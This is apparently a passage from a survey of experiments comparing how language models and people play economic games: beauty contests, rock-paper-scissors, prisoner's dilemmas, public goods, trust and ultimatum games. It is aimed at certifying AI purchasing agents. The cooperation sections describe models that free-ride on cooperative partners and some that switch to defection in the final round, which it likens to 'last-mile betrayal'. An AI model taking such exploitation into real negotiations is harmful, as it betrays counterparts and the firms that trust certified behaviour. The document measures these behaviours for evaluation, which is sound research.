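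Individual people are harder to predict than group averages. After Costa-Gomes and Crawford checked for missing types, the guesses of 30 of the 88 participants still did not reliably fit any type. There is also evidence against a single all-purpose model. QRE did well in the prisoner's dilemma experiments above, but Costa-Gomes and Crawford note that guesses in Nagel's contests cluster at particular numbers, which does not look like the smooth spread of errors that QRE predicts.

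More recently, researchers have used machine learning to see how much the hand-written models miss. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, took 129,087 choices by 411 people who had played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents, for up to 300 rounds at a time. Most of the opponents followed simple patterns that an attentive player could exploit. The researchers compared four ways of predicting a person's next move:

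- Nash equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one-third
- an extended form of experience-weighted attraction, with separate scores for each possible history of the last two rounds
- a neural network that learns patterns from the sequence of moves
- short computer programs written by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly proposes changes to a program, and the system selects for versions that predict well and are simple to read.

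The discovered programs scored better on cross-validated likelihood than the other methods. So people's behaviour contained regularities that the established learning model had missed, even after the researchers had adapted it to this game. The best simple program for people combined a running value for each move, based on past rewards, with a model of the opponent's next move. Both parts were familiar, though, since experience-weighted attraction also mixes learning from rewards with learning about opponents.

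The result comes from one game against programs, so it does not show how the methods would compare when people bargain or share a resource. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a program that predicts well may still work quite differently from the mind it imitates. They used automated search partly because language models may not share the habits described in models of human behaviour, and they ran the same procedure on language models' moves.

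## How many steps ahead do AI agents reason, and can they randomise?

How people play the same games is a natural baseline for judging how far ahead an AI agent reasons. In Nagel's two-thirds beauty contest, the average opening guess was 36.73. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) found nearly the same average, 36.56, for the guesses that participants suggested to a teammate. An earlier experiment with the same method found an average of 43.93, and the paper attributes the gap to different participants.

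That average combines players who reason at several levels, so an AI agent that always named 37 would match it but behave like hardly any human player.

### Lower guesses than people's

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 versions of the beauty contest that other researchers had already run with people. Each model played each version 50 times. The prompt described the other players, for example as undergraduates, and told the model it had the same knowledge and intelligence as them. The researchers also reworded the contests with synonyms and, separately, presented them as a challenge on a television show. The table gives the average guesses in Nagel's two-thirds contest.

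| Player | Original prompt | Synonyms | Television show |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Nagel) | 36.73 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 33.52 | 28.98 |
| GPT-4o | 22.01 | 18.72 | 22.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.22 | 16.96 | 17.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.86 | 7.46 | 13.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.80 | 6.60 | 0.00 |

All five models guessed lower than people did. A lower guess ranks as deeper reasoning on the level-k scale, but it is not always better play. With the original prompt, the GPT models would have come close to the target of about 24.5 in Nagel's groups, and Llama would have missed it by more than 20 points.

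The prompt's wording also affects the measured level. Replacing words with synonyms was enough to move GPT-4o mini from 22.2 to 33.5, or from level 2 to level 1. A certifier who used only one prompt would have reported a level that was partly due to its wording.

The models also changed their guesses to suit their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 27.88 on average against people with low scores on a test of reflective thinking and 8.48 against people with high scores. The same model therefore played between levels 1 and 2 against the first group and between levels 4 and 5 against the second. A guess reflects how far a player expects others to reason, so it sets only a lower limit on how far the player could reason.

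The two-player contest avoids this problem, because a player who guesses 0 cannot lose, whatever the other player does. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 500 explanations that the models gave in two such contests, and it found none that made this point. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses ranged from 18.66 to 25.96. People often miss the point too. In the human experiment on which these contests were based, only 10% of students chose 0.

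Bigger models generally guessed lower. Among older Llama models, the average guess in Nagel's contest fell from 53.00 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to 17.66 for the largest, with 405 billion. The 70-billion version averaged 34.08, close to the average for people, but only because guesses fell as models grew and happened to be near the human average at that size.

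### Models and people on one scale

The beauty contest is famous, so a model may have learned the answer from its training text. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) also uses the less familiar guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. Kader and Lee had language models play the original study's 16 games, 100 times each, and fitted the cognitive hierarchy model both to their guesses and to those of the study's 88 human players. They left out two of the six language models because these could not reliably pick the best guess even when told what the other player would do.

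| Player | Average steps of reasoning (τ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 2.84 | 1.78–4.08 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | 1.94 | 1.29–2.91 |
| People | 1.78 | 0.81–3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.51 | 0.68–2.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.00–1.43 |

Every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. On this evidence, o1 reasoned roughly one step further than people, and the other two reasoning models reasoned about as far as people did, although the intervals overlap a lot.

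The ranking does not carry over to other games. In the ordinary two-thirds beauty contest, Kader and Lee estimated a τ of 4.42 for o1 and 4.00 for Claude 4 Sonnet. They then raised the target from two-thirds to four-thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning leads to a higher number and the equilibrium is 100. The arithmetic is no harder, but the estimate for o1 fell to 0.95 and those for every other model fell to 0. Kader and Lee suggest that the training data mostly contained the downward version, which would mean that the models' apparent depth of reasoning came partly from familiarity with that version.

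The models also did badly in the 11–20 game. Each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. People mostly play at levels 2 and 3, with a τ just over 3. OpenAI o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet often asked for 20, the level-0 choice, or chose with no apparent pattern.

The fitted numbers should be treated with some caution even for people. Kader and Lee's best estimate of τ for Nagel's participants in the two-thirds contest is 0, although almost half of those guesses were close to what levels 1 and 2 would choose. Their estimates from the guessing games are easier to trust because Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed those games to tell the levels apart.

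### One family of models, 360 settings

Most of these comparisons don't separate the effects of a model's size, developer and settings. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, separated them by testing a single family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models came in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each as a base model, which continues a text, and as a version tuned to follow instructions. Teo tested these 12 models with five temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output), two degrees of numerical compression and three wordings of the game, making 360 combinations.

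In the beauty contest, copies of one model clustered at one or two numbers, while people spread over several levels of reasoning. Raising the temperature widened the clusters but didn't create new ones. Teo could get closer to the human spread only by pooling different settings. On Teo's measure of relative spread, one combination of settings scored 0.109, a pool of combinations scored 0.179 and people scored 0.200. A firm that runs 50 copies of one agent should therefore not expect them to differ from each other as much as 50 people would.

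Guesses mostly fell as the models got bigger, with two exceptions. The 32-billion model named 44.4 at every temperature, with almost no variation. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the top of the range instead of from the average, which gives the usual sequence of 50, 33.3 and 22.2. The 3-billion model named about 0.9, near the equilibrium, under heavy compression and about 44.5, near level 0, under lighter compression, although compression had no systematic effect across the 360 combinations in Teo's other game. Certifiers would need to test the exact version that a firm will deploy.

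The other game was a public goods game with groups of four, ten rounds and 20 tokens per player in each round. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Teo compared the models with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen, Switzerland, and whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose, and the average for each model size rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations of settings, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round.

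Teo concludes that the models are "static" players, which retrieve a way of playing that fits the type of game and then stick to it.

- Teo told each model what the others would contribute on average. For every extra token from the others, the 32-billion model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, much like people who cooperate if others do. Smaller models responded less.
- Teo also varied how the game would end. The tuned 32-billion model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had a known length. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept giving its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. A selfish player would give nothing, and people typically give somewhat less.

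The final-round result is good evidence that these models do not reason backwards from the end. The flat contributions are weaker evidence because they could have another cause. In human groups, contributions fall partly because cooperative players meet others who give less and then reduce their own contributions. Teo's groups contained copies of one model with identical settings, so there may have been few free riders to cause this decline. Copies that exactly matched each other's contributions would also keep them flat.

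Models adjust from round to round in some other games. Kader and Lee ran a ten-round beauty contest among copies of each model, with the average announced after every round. By the end, all but Gemini 1.5 were guessing close to 0. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that agents also moved towards equilibrium after starting at levels 0 to 1, a lower level of reasoning than people show.

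Teo also tried a version in which players could pay to fine each other. This option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, the models fined generous players more than stingy ones. Teo treats this last result as provisional, partly because it was unstable across sizes and wordings.

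The study is a working draft by one author and covers one family of models from 2024. Teo points out that larger models in another researcher's benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round, so the failure to reason backwards may not apply to current systems.

### Opponents described and opponents observed

A tester can infer a player's level from a game only if every level leads to a different action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, show how easily this condition fails. Suppose two players divide a pile of goods and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some of the goods, and a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player claims whatever level 1 leaves, which is what level 0 claimed, so the tester cannot tell levels 0 and 2 apart.

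Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games that keep levels 0 to 9 distinct. In one, five players sit in a ring and each asks for between 1 and 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, or 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. The requests for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model cannot produce this sequence by subtracting the same number each time, and is unlikely to have seen the sequence before.

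Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro played against opponents at reasoning levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how far the opponent reasons. In the other, the model had to work this out and could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose the action one level above the opponent, from the worst model to the best.

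| Game | Opponent described | Only past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring game | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand game | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

Given a description, the models could follow up to ten steps of reasoning, far more than people usually show. Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game but was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. It calculated each best response correctly but tended to stop one step early. The models' written reasoning also closely matched what they then did.

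The scoring may explain part of the apparent collapse in the past-moves column for two of the games. The past moves contained random errors, drawn from a logit formula like the one in quantal response equilibrium, and these were much more common in some games than in others. Under that formula, a level-1 opponent in the 11–20 game makes the same request about 96% of the time. In the Nash demand game, each player asks for between 1 and 20 and gets it if the two requests total no more than 20. If they total more, only the lower bidder receives anything, which is 80% of their request. A level-1 opponent there asks for 19 only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less.

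Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as correct against this opponent because it is the best response to 19. Against the opponent's actual moves, 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while 15 earns about 10.5. A model that read the history well and tried to earn as much as possible would therefore get the question wrong. The low scores show that the models did not respond to the opponent's underlying level, but the models may still have played well. A certifier could check this by also recording what each model earned.

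### Learning an opponent's habits

Longer games give an agent more to learn from. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 computer opponents that 411 people had faced. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than the people did. These models found the simpler opponents' patterns sooner, though people eventually won at a similar rate against those opponents. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on. Some opponents tried to predict the player's next move. Against the two hardest of these, people did worse than random play, while the three stronger models did slightly better than random.

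For all four models, the discovered programs predicted moves better than the adapted version of experience-weighted attraction. The program that fit people predicted the models relatively poorly, and vice versa. So in this game, a certifier who relied on a learning model designed for people would have missed regularities in how the AI agents played.

The simplest good programs suggest that the players differed in how much detail they tracked about their opponent's moves. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models count how often each move follows each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table. All of these programs are level-1 players, because none accounts for an opponent who is modelling it in return, so a report that gave only the level would rate people and GPT-5.1 the same.

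Slightly older models were easier to beat. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, set six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, against two simple bots. One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that would have beaten its last one. On average, the models finished 4.50 wins ahead of this bot, and people finished 2.01 ahead. The other bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that would have lost to its last one. People finished 6.42 wins ahead of this bot, but the models finished 6.44 behind. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst, at about 20 wins behind. A model that beats one predictable opponent may therefore still lose to another.

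### Knowing the odds without playing them

In some games, a predictable player will lose, so players need to randomise. In equilibrium, their next moves should not depend on the result of the previous round. Zheng and colleagues tested for this dependence and found it to be statistically significant for 36 of 90 people and 63 of 126 model runs, so neither group randomised well.

In a simpler task, *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked language models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, repeating each request 100 times in separate conversations. The models answered "0" almost every time when asked for "1" 49% of the time, but switched to "1" almost every time when the requested probability was just above 50%. All eight models behaved this way, and setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference.

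In a version of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, five models could work out the right probabilities but did not follow them when they played. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 simply chose the option with the higher probability, and the other three followed irregular patterns.

If the two buyers choosing between North and South each correctly calculate that they should pick North 75% of the time, but then always pick it because it is the likelier option, they will collide on every order instead of on five out of eight. A certifier who checked only their written reasoning would not find the error.

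Yang and Zhang asked the models for ten answers at once. The overall share of "1" answers came closer to the target because the models used later answers to balance earlier ones. But the results were too regular. With a target of 15%, most models usually gave exactly one "1" in ten, which random draws would produce only 35% of the time. An opponent who noticed the balancing could exploit it.

Agents randomise better when they use code. When the researchers explicitly asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to use code, both produced the right frequencies. But an agent still has to recognise that it needs to randomise. When Yang and Zhang presented a game much like matching pennies as a choice between a luxury and an affordable product, the models were more inclined to try to outguess the rival than to work out how often to choose each. A certifier could require the firm to give its agent a random-number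 tool, then check in repeated runs that the agent uses it when it needs to randomise. Newer models may also do better than those tested.

### How people play against models

Many agents will deal with people, as Pactum's agents do when they negotiate with Walmart's suppliers. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested whether people play differently when they know their opponents are language models. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player beauty contest for a £3 prize, once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average, and more students chose 0 against the models than against other students. The students who reasoned best accounted for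 most of the change.

Students who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both models instead named 50, the level-0 guess. This mistake did not hurt the students, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both name 50. In a negotiation, however, someone who overestimated an agent might give away too much. Data on how people treat each other are therefore a poor guide to how they will treat an agent they know is an AI. People's expectations of AI have also probably changed since 2024.

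### What each design tells a certifier about depth

The experiments measure different things under the name of depth, so a certificate that mentions it should also name the design.

| Design | What a certifier may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One beauty contest | How far the model expects these opponents to reason, given this prompt | Whether it calculated its guess or remembered it |
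| Many guessing games with different limits | Which level, if any, fits the model's choices consistently | Whether the same level holds in another kind of game |
| Opponents described by level | How many steps the model can carry out on request | Whether it would judge an opponent's level correctly by itself |
| Opponents known from past moves | Whether it can turn a record of behaviour into a good reply | Whether errors come from shallow reasoning or from a noisy record |
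| Long repeated games | How quickly it learns and exploits a habit | How it would fare against an opponent that learns too |

The past-moves design is the closest to a purchasing agent's job, because the agent will have a supplier's earlier prices but won't be told how far ahead the supplier thinks. *BehaviorBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to the beauty contest by having a model choose numbers to try to win against records of real people's play. This directly tests whether the model predicts its opponents, without the tester having to assign anyone a level. To certify an agent that will mostly meet other agents, the tester would need records of how those agents play.

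## Do AI agents cooperate, reciprocate and punish as people do?

An agent that predicts its counterpart well can use the prediction to build a lasting arrangement or to exploit the other side. Economists have spent decades measuring what people do in this position. AI agents mostly behave differently, so a certifier generally can't reuse those figures. AI agents also differ so much from one another that no single set of figures could replace the human ones.

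### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games, recording 826,990 decisions over 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the full history of play. The prompts labelled the options with letters such as J and F so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the models' choices.

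The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated about 37% of the time. The models were more alike in other respects. They coordinated in 62% to 85% of rounds, and their scores for strategic depth ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

The comparison is rough because the 37% for people comes from prisoner's dilemmas played once, while the models' rates are averages over ten games, most of them repeated. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, and the other three involve a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that is only worth visiting if few others go. The bar game has no cooperative choice in the usual sense.

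The range also combines two experiments. In the first, sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. A fixed strategy follows a set rule, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In the second, the other nine models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only fixed strategies, once each. GPT-5 Nano was in the first experiment and Opus 4.6 in the second, so they faced different opponents. That cannot explain most of the gap between them, because even when an opponent had just cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time and Opus 4.6 92.8%.

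### Dilemmas played once

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave one-shot dilemmas to four pairs of models, 100 times each. One model in each pair answers directly, and the other reasons first. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Models (direct, reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, direct | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning |
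|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

Nearly every figure is close to 0 or 100%. Copies of one model mostly make the same choice, whereas a rate of 37% among people means that some cooperate and others don't. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which surveys earlier comparisons, lists a less extreme 65% for the much older GPT-3.5.

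Cooperation may have fallen towards zero in more recent models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas and found that all six always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. But the paper refers to models "instructed with selfish goals", while Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal, so the instructions may explain part of the difference in results.

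Instructions can have an effect this large. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small open-weight models, which anyone can download, in several classic games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B always cooperated under a neutral prompt and never did when the prompt described them as self-interested. A purchasing agent is told to save its firm money, so a certifier who tests the model without that instruction could easily overestimate how much the agent will cooperate.

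### Reasoning models and free riding

Li and Shirado's table suggests that reasoning makes models less cooperative, and they tested this more directly by making GPT-4o reason before it chose. Its cooperation rate in the one-shot public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

GPT-4o and o1 then played in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and shared in what GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on, and in groups with two of each, cooperation fell below 50%. A firm that compared the two agents within one group would prefer o1, although every firm would earn less if they all chose o1.

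*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in groups of seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The four models that answer directly contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3.

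Even so, more reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. In the same study, o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens as its reasoning setting increased, though the last figure comes from a single run. In Affonso's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3. Most of Affonso's games were repeated, and repetition can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, which may explain why reasoning reduced cooperation less there.

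### The same partner, or a new one each time

People cooperate more with a partner they will meet again, and some AI models seem to do the same. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition helped their more capable models to cooperate, and that much of this cooperation disappeared when partners varied. But most of the small open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) either cooperated a lot with both fixed and changing partners or cooperated more when partners changed.

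AI agents match human groups less well in how their behaviour changes over time. In the human data that Bin Tareaf collected, contributions to a public good start at about 50% of the endowment and fall to about 15% by round ten. Eight of eleven models started within ten percentage points of the human figure, but none finished that close. Seven finished higher than they started, three stayed level and only one declined. Contributions from Teo's Qwen 2.5 models had also mostly stayed flat or risen. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where average human cooperation is usually between 20% and 50%, ten models cooperated at least 73% of the time and two at most 7%. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed cut Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

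An agent's memory can influence its cooperation as much as the identity of its partner. In one experiment in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80, while Gemma 3 12B stayed at 100%. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) gave agents written lessons from earlier games, most of them short dilemmas in which defecting is profitable. In a later ten-round public goods game, these agents earned 27% less than agents with no lessons, and many justified defecting by pointing to the earlier betrayals. Agents with neutral lessons did better than either group. A certifier who tests a new agent for ten rounds may therefore learn little about how an agent with six months of notes will behave.

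*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports more cooperation between similar models across 276 pairings of 23 models. Affonso also found that most models cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. Tests in self-play, where a model meets only its own copies, will therefore tend to overstate cooperation in a mixed population.

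### Changes between versions

When a firm upgrades its model, the new agent may behave very differently. Affonso ran two experiments, and each row below compares models from the same experiment, so they faced similar opponents.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
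| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Among the cheaper models, OpenAI's became less cooperative over the generations while Google's became more so. Affonso presents this as the trend for each company's models as a whole, but the larger models do not show it. GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less cooperative than Gemini 3 Pro. The results for these larger models rest on only 56 to 90 games each, but the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance alone.

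A procurement agent that moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would go from defecting in half of its choices to 94% of them. A certificate that named only the developer would not show this change. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, although Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation. Only Anthropic's models cluster, in two groups, with the small Haiku models near 40% and the larger ones near 70%. The gap between these groups is uncertain because the larger models played only against fixed strategies.

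### Reciprocity

Many people cooperate only if others do. To see whether models do the same, Affonso measured how often each one cooperated just after its opponent had cooperated and just after its opponent had defected.

| Type | Example | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
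| Moderate reciprocator | GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Weak reciprocator | GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Twenty-one of the 25 models are reciprocators or grudge-holders, so reciprocity carries over to AI agents better than most human habits do. The four exceptions matter to a certifier because three of them, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, defect almost regardless of what their partner does. A counterpart could also learn to get more cooperation out of the fourth, Llama 3.3, by defecting against it.

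There isn't enough evidence to call these models "grudge-holders". Affonso likens them to grim trigger, a strategy that defects forever after a single betrayal. But tit-for-tat also defects right after a defection, so a near-zero rate of cooperation at that point is consistent with both strategies. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections and still appears among the strict reciprocators. To tell the two strategies apart, a tester could have the opponent defect once and then cooperate for several rounds, and check whether the agent starts cooperating again. This test would be worth running on a purchasing agent, because an agent that never forgives could end a useful contract over one late delivery.

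### The last round

In the experiments that Affonso cites, 10% to 20% of people still cooperated in the last round when they knew it was the last. The models followed three main patterns.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating more than half the time until the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round nine and then always defected. GPT-4.1 did almost the same, with its cooperation rate falling from 47.1% to 1.5%. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Some models fit none of these patterns neatly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% to 32.2%.

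Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, but concedes that they may not reason backwards from the last round. The figures fit the second explanation quite well. Opus 4.6 may just have kept reciprocating as though there were more rounds to come. If about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, its usual rates of reciprocity would produce a last-round cooperation rate of 57%.

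Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the last-mile betrayal that Reid and colleagues warn about. A certifier would see it only by telling the agent which round is the last and then playing that round. In a test that stopped after nine rounds, or never told the agent when the game would end, Gemini 3 Pro would appear about as cooperative as Opus 4.6 by the end.

Some last-round defection may also be a memorised pattern. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3 32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds, even though this could only lose it points. It had probably learned from its training text that players defect at the end.

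### Paying to punish

People often pay to punish free riders, and contributions usually rise when punishment is possible. In the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design, participants could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments, and they punished 1.66 times for every reward. Agents in the nine model set-ups punished between 0 and 0.88 times per reward. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, so agents could reward each other repeatedly without reducing the group's total, whereas a punishment cost one token and destroyed three of the recipient's.

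Models can be willing to punish. Li and Shirado told models that one participant had taken points from another, then gave the models the option of paying to penalise the taker. GPT-4o paid in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%, and the Google and DeepSeek models paid in at least 81%.

Models differ most from people in how punishment affects the group. When Bin Tareaf added a punishment option to the public goods game, final contributions fell in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The models that spent most on punishment had the steepest falls. Falling contributions may also have provoked fines, but the comparison with and without the option shows that adding it lowered contributions in those four models. Teo had earlier found the same with Qwen 2.5. A platform that lets agents fine one another in the hope of copying human groups could therefore reduce cooperation.

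### Trust

In the usual trust game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. People send about half of what they have, and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. Models scored between 0.03 (GPT-5 Nano) and 0.66 (Claude Opus 4.5) on Affonso's trust index, which runs from 0 to 1. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot trust game, where both players move at once, every model defected.

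A certifier cannot infer a model's trust score from its cooperation rate. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time but scored 0.59 for trust, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. Cooperation is also a poor guide to bargaining, because the models that cooperated most did not demand smaller shares when they negotiated.

### Unfair offers

People in the ultimatum game offer about 40% of the sum on average and reject about 16% of offers, mostly low ones. These averages come largely from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, and rejection rates vary considerably between cultures. Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Only one of Bin Tareaf's twelve small models came close to the human average, and the others offered from 20% to 60%.

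Models tend to accept lower offers than people do in the ultimatum game. Teo notes that people frequently reject offers below roughly 30% of the total. Li and Shirado asked six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for the lowest offer they would accept, and the models' average answers ranged from 7% to 22%. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a responder who refuses anything below 10% has an α, the weight a player puts on getting less than the other, of only 0.125.

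But a rejection threshold is evidence of a preference only if it changes with the payoffs. Bin Tareaf gave responders a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, first in the ordinary game and then in a version that paid 40 points for rejecting. A responder maximising its points should refuse everything below 40 in the second version. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek R1 and the only one trained to reason, did this. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting paid 40. Qwen3 32B began to refuse offers of 30 or less but still accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it had learned the human threshold from its training text. Two other models refused nearly everything in the ordinary game, where rejecting pays nothing. An average rejection rate would not show these differences.

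Models that play assigned characters can behave more like people. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of agents with profiles drawn from survey respondents played ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0% to 26.9%, and the rejection rate peaked at 19%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more unfair offers, as it does in people, though the paper adds that this result may have been in the models' training data.

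### Coordination and what one word can change

Affonso found that models coordinate at similar rates, but they may not coordinate well. Teo describes a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Akata and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest but did worse than people in the battle of the sexes. In that game, both players gain by making the same choice, but they prefer different choices.

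Even brief communication can greatly increase cooperation between AI agents. Madmoun and Lahlou used a four-player stag hunt, in which a joint project yields a large reward only if everyone joins, and each player can choose a smaller, safe reward instead. Without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated. When each agent could send one word beforehand, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The messages were not binding, but once the agents expected each other to join, joining was also in their own interest.

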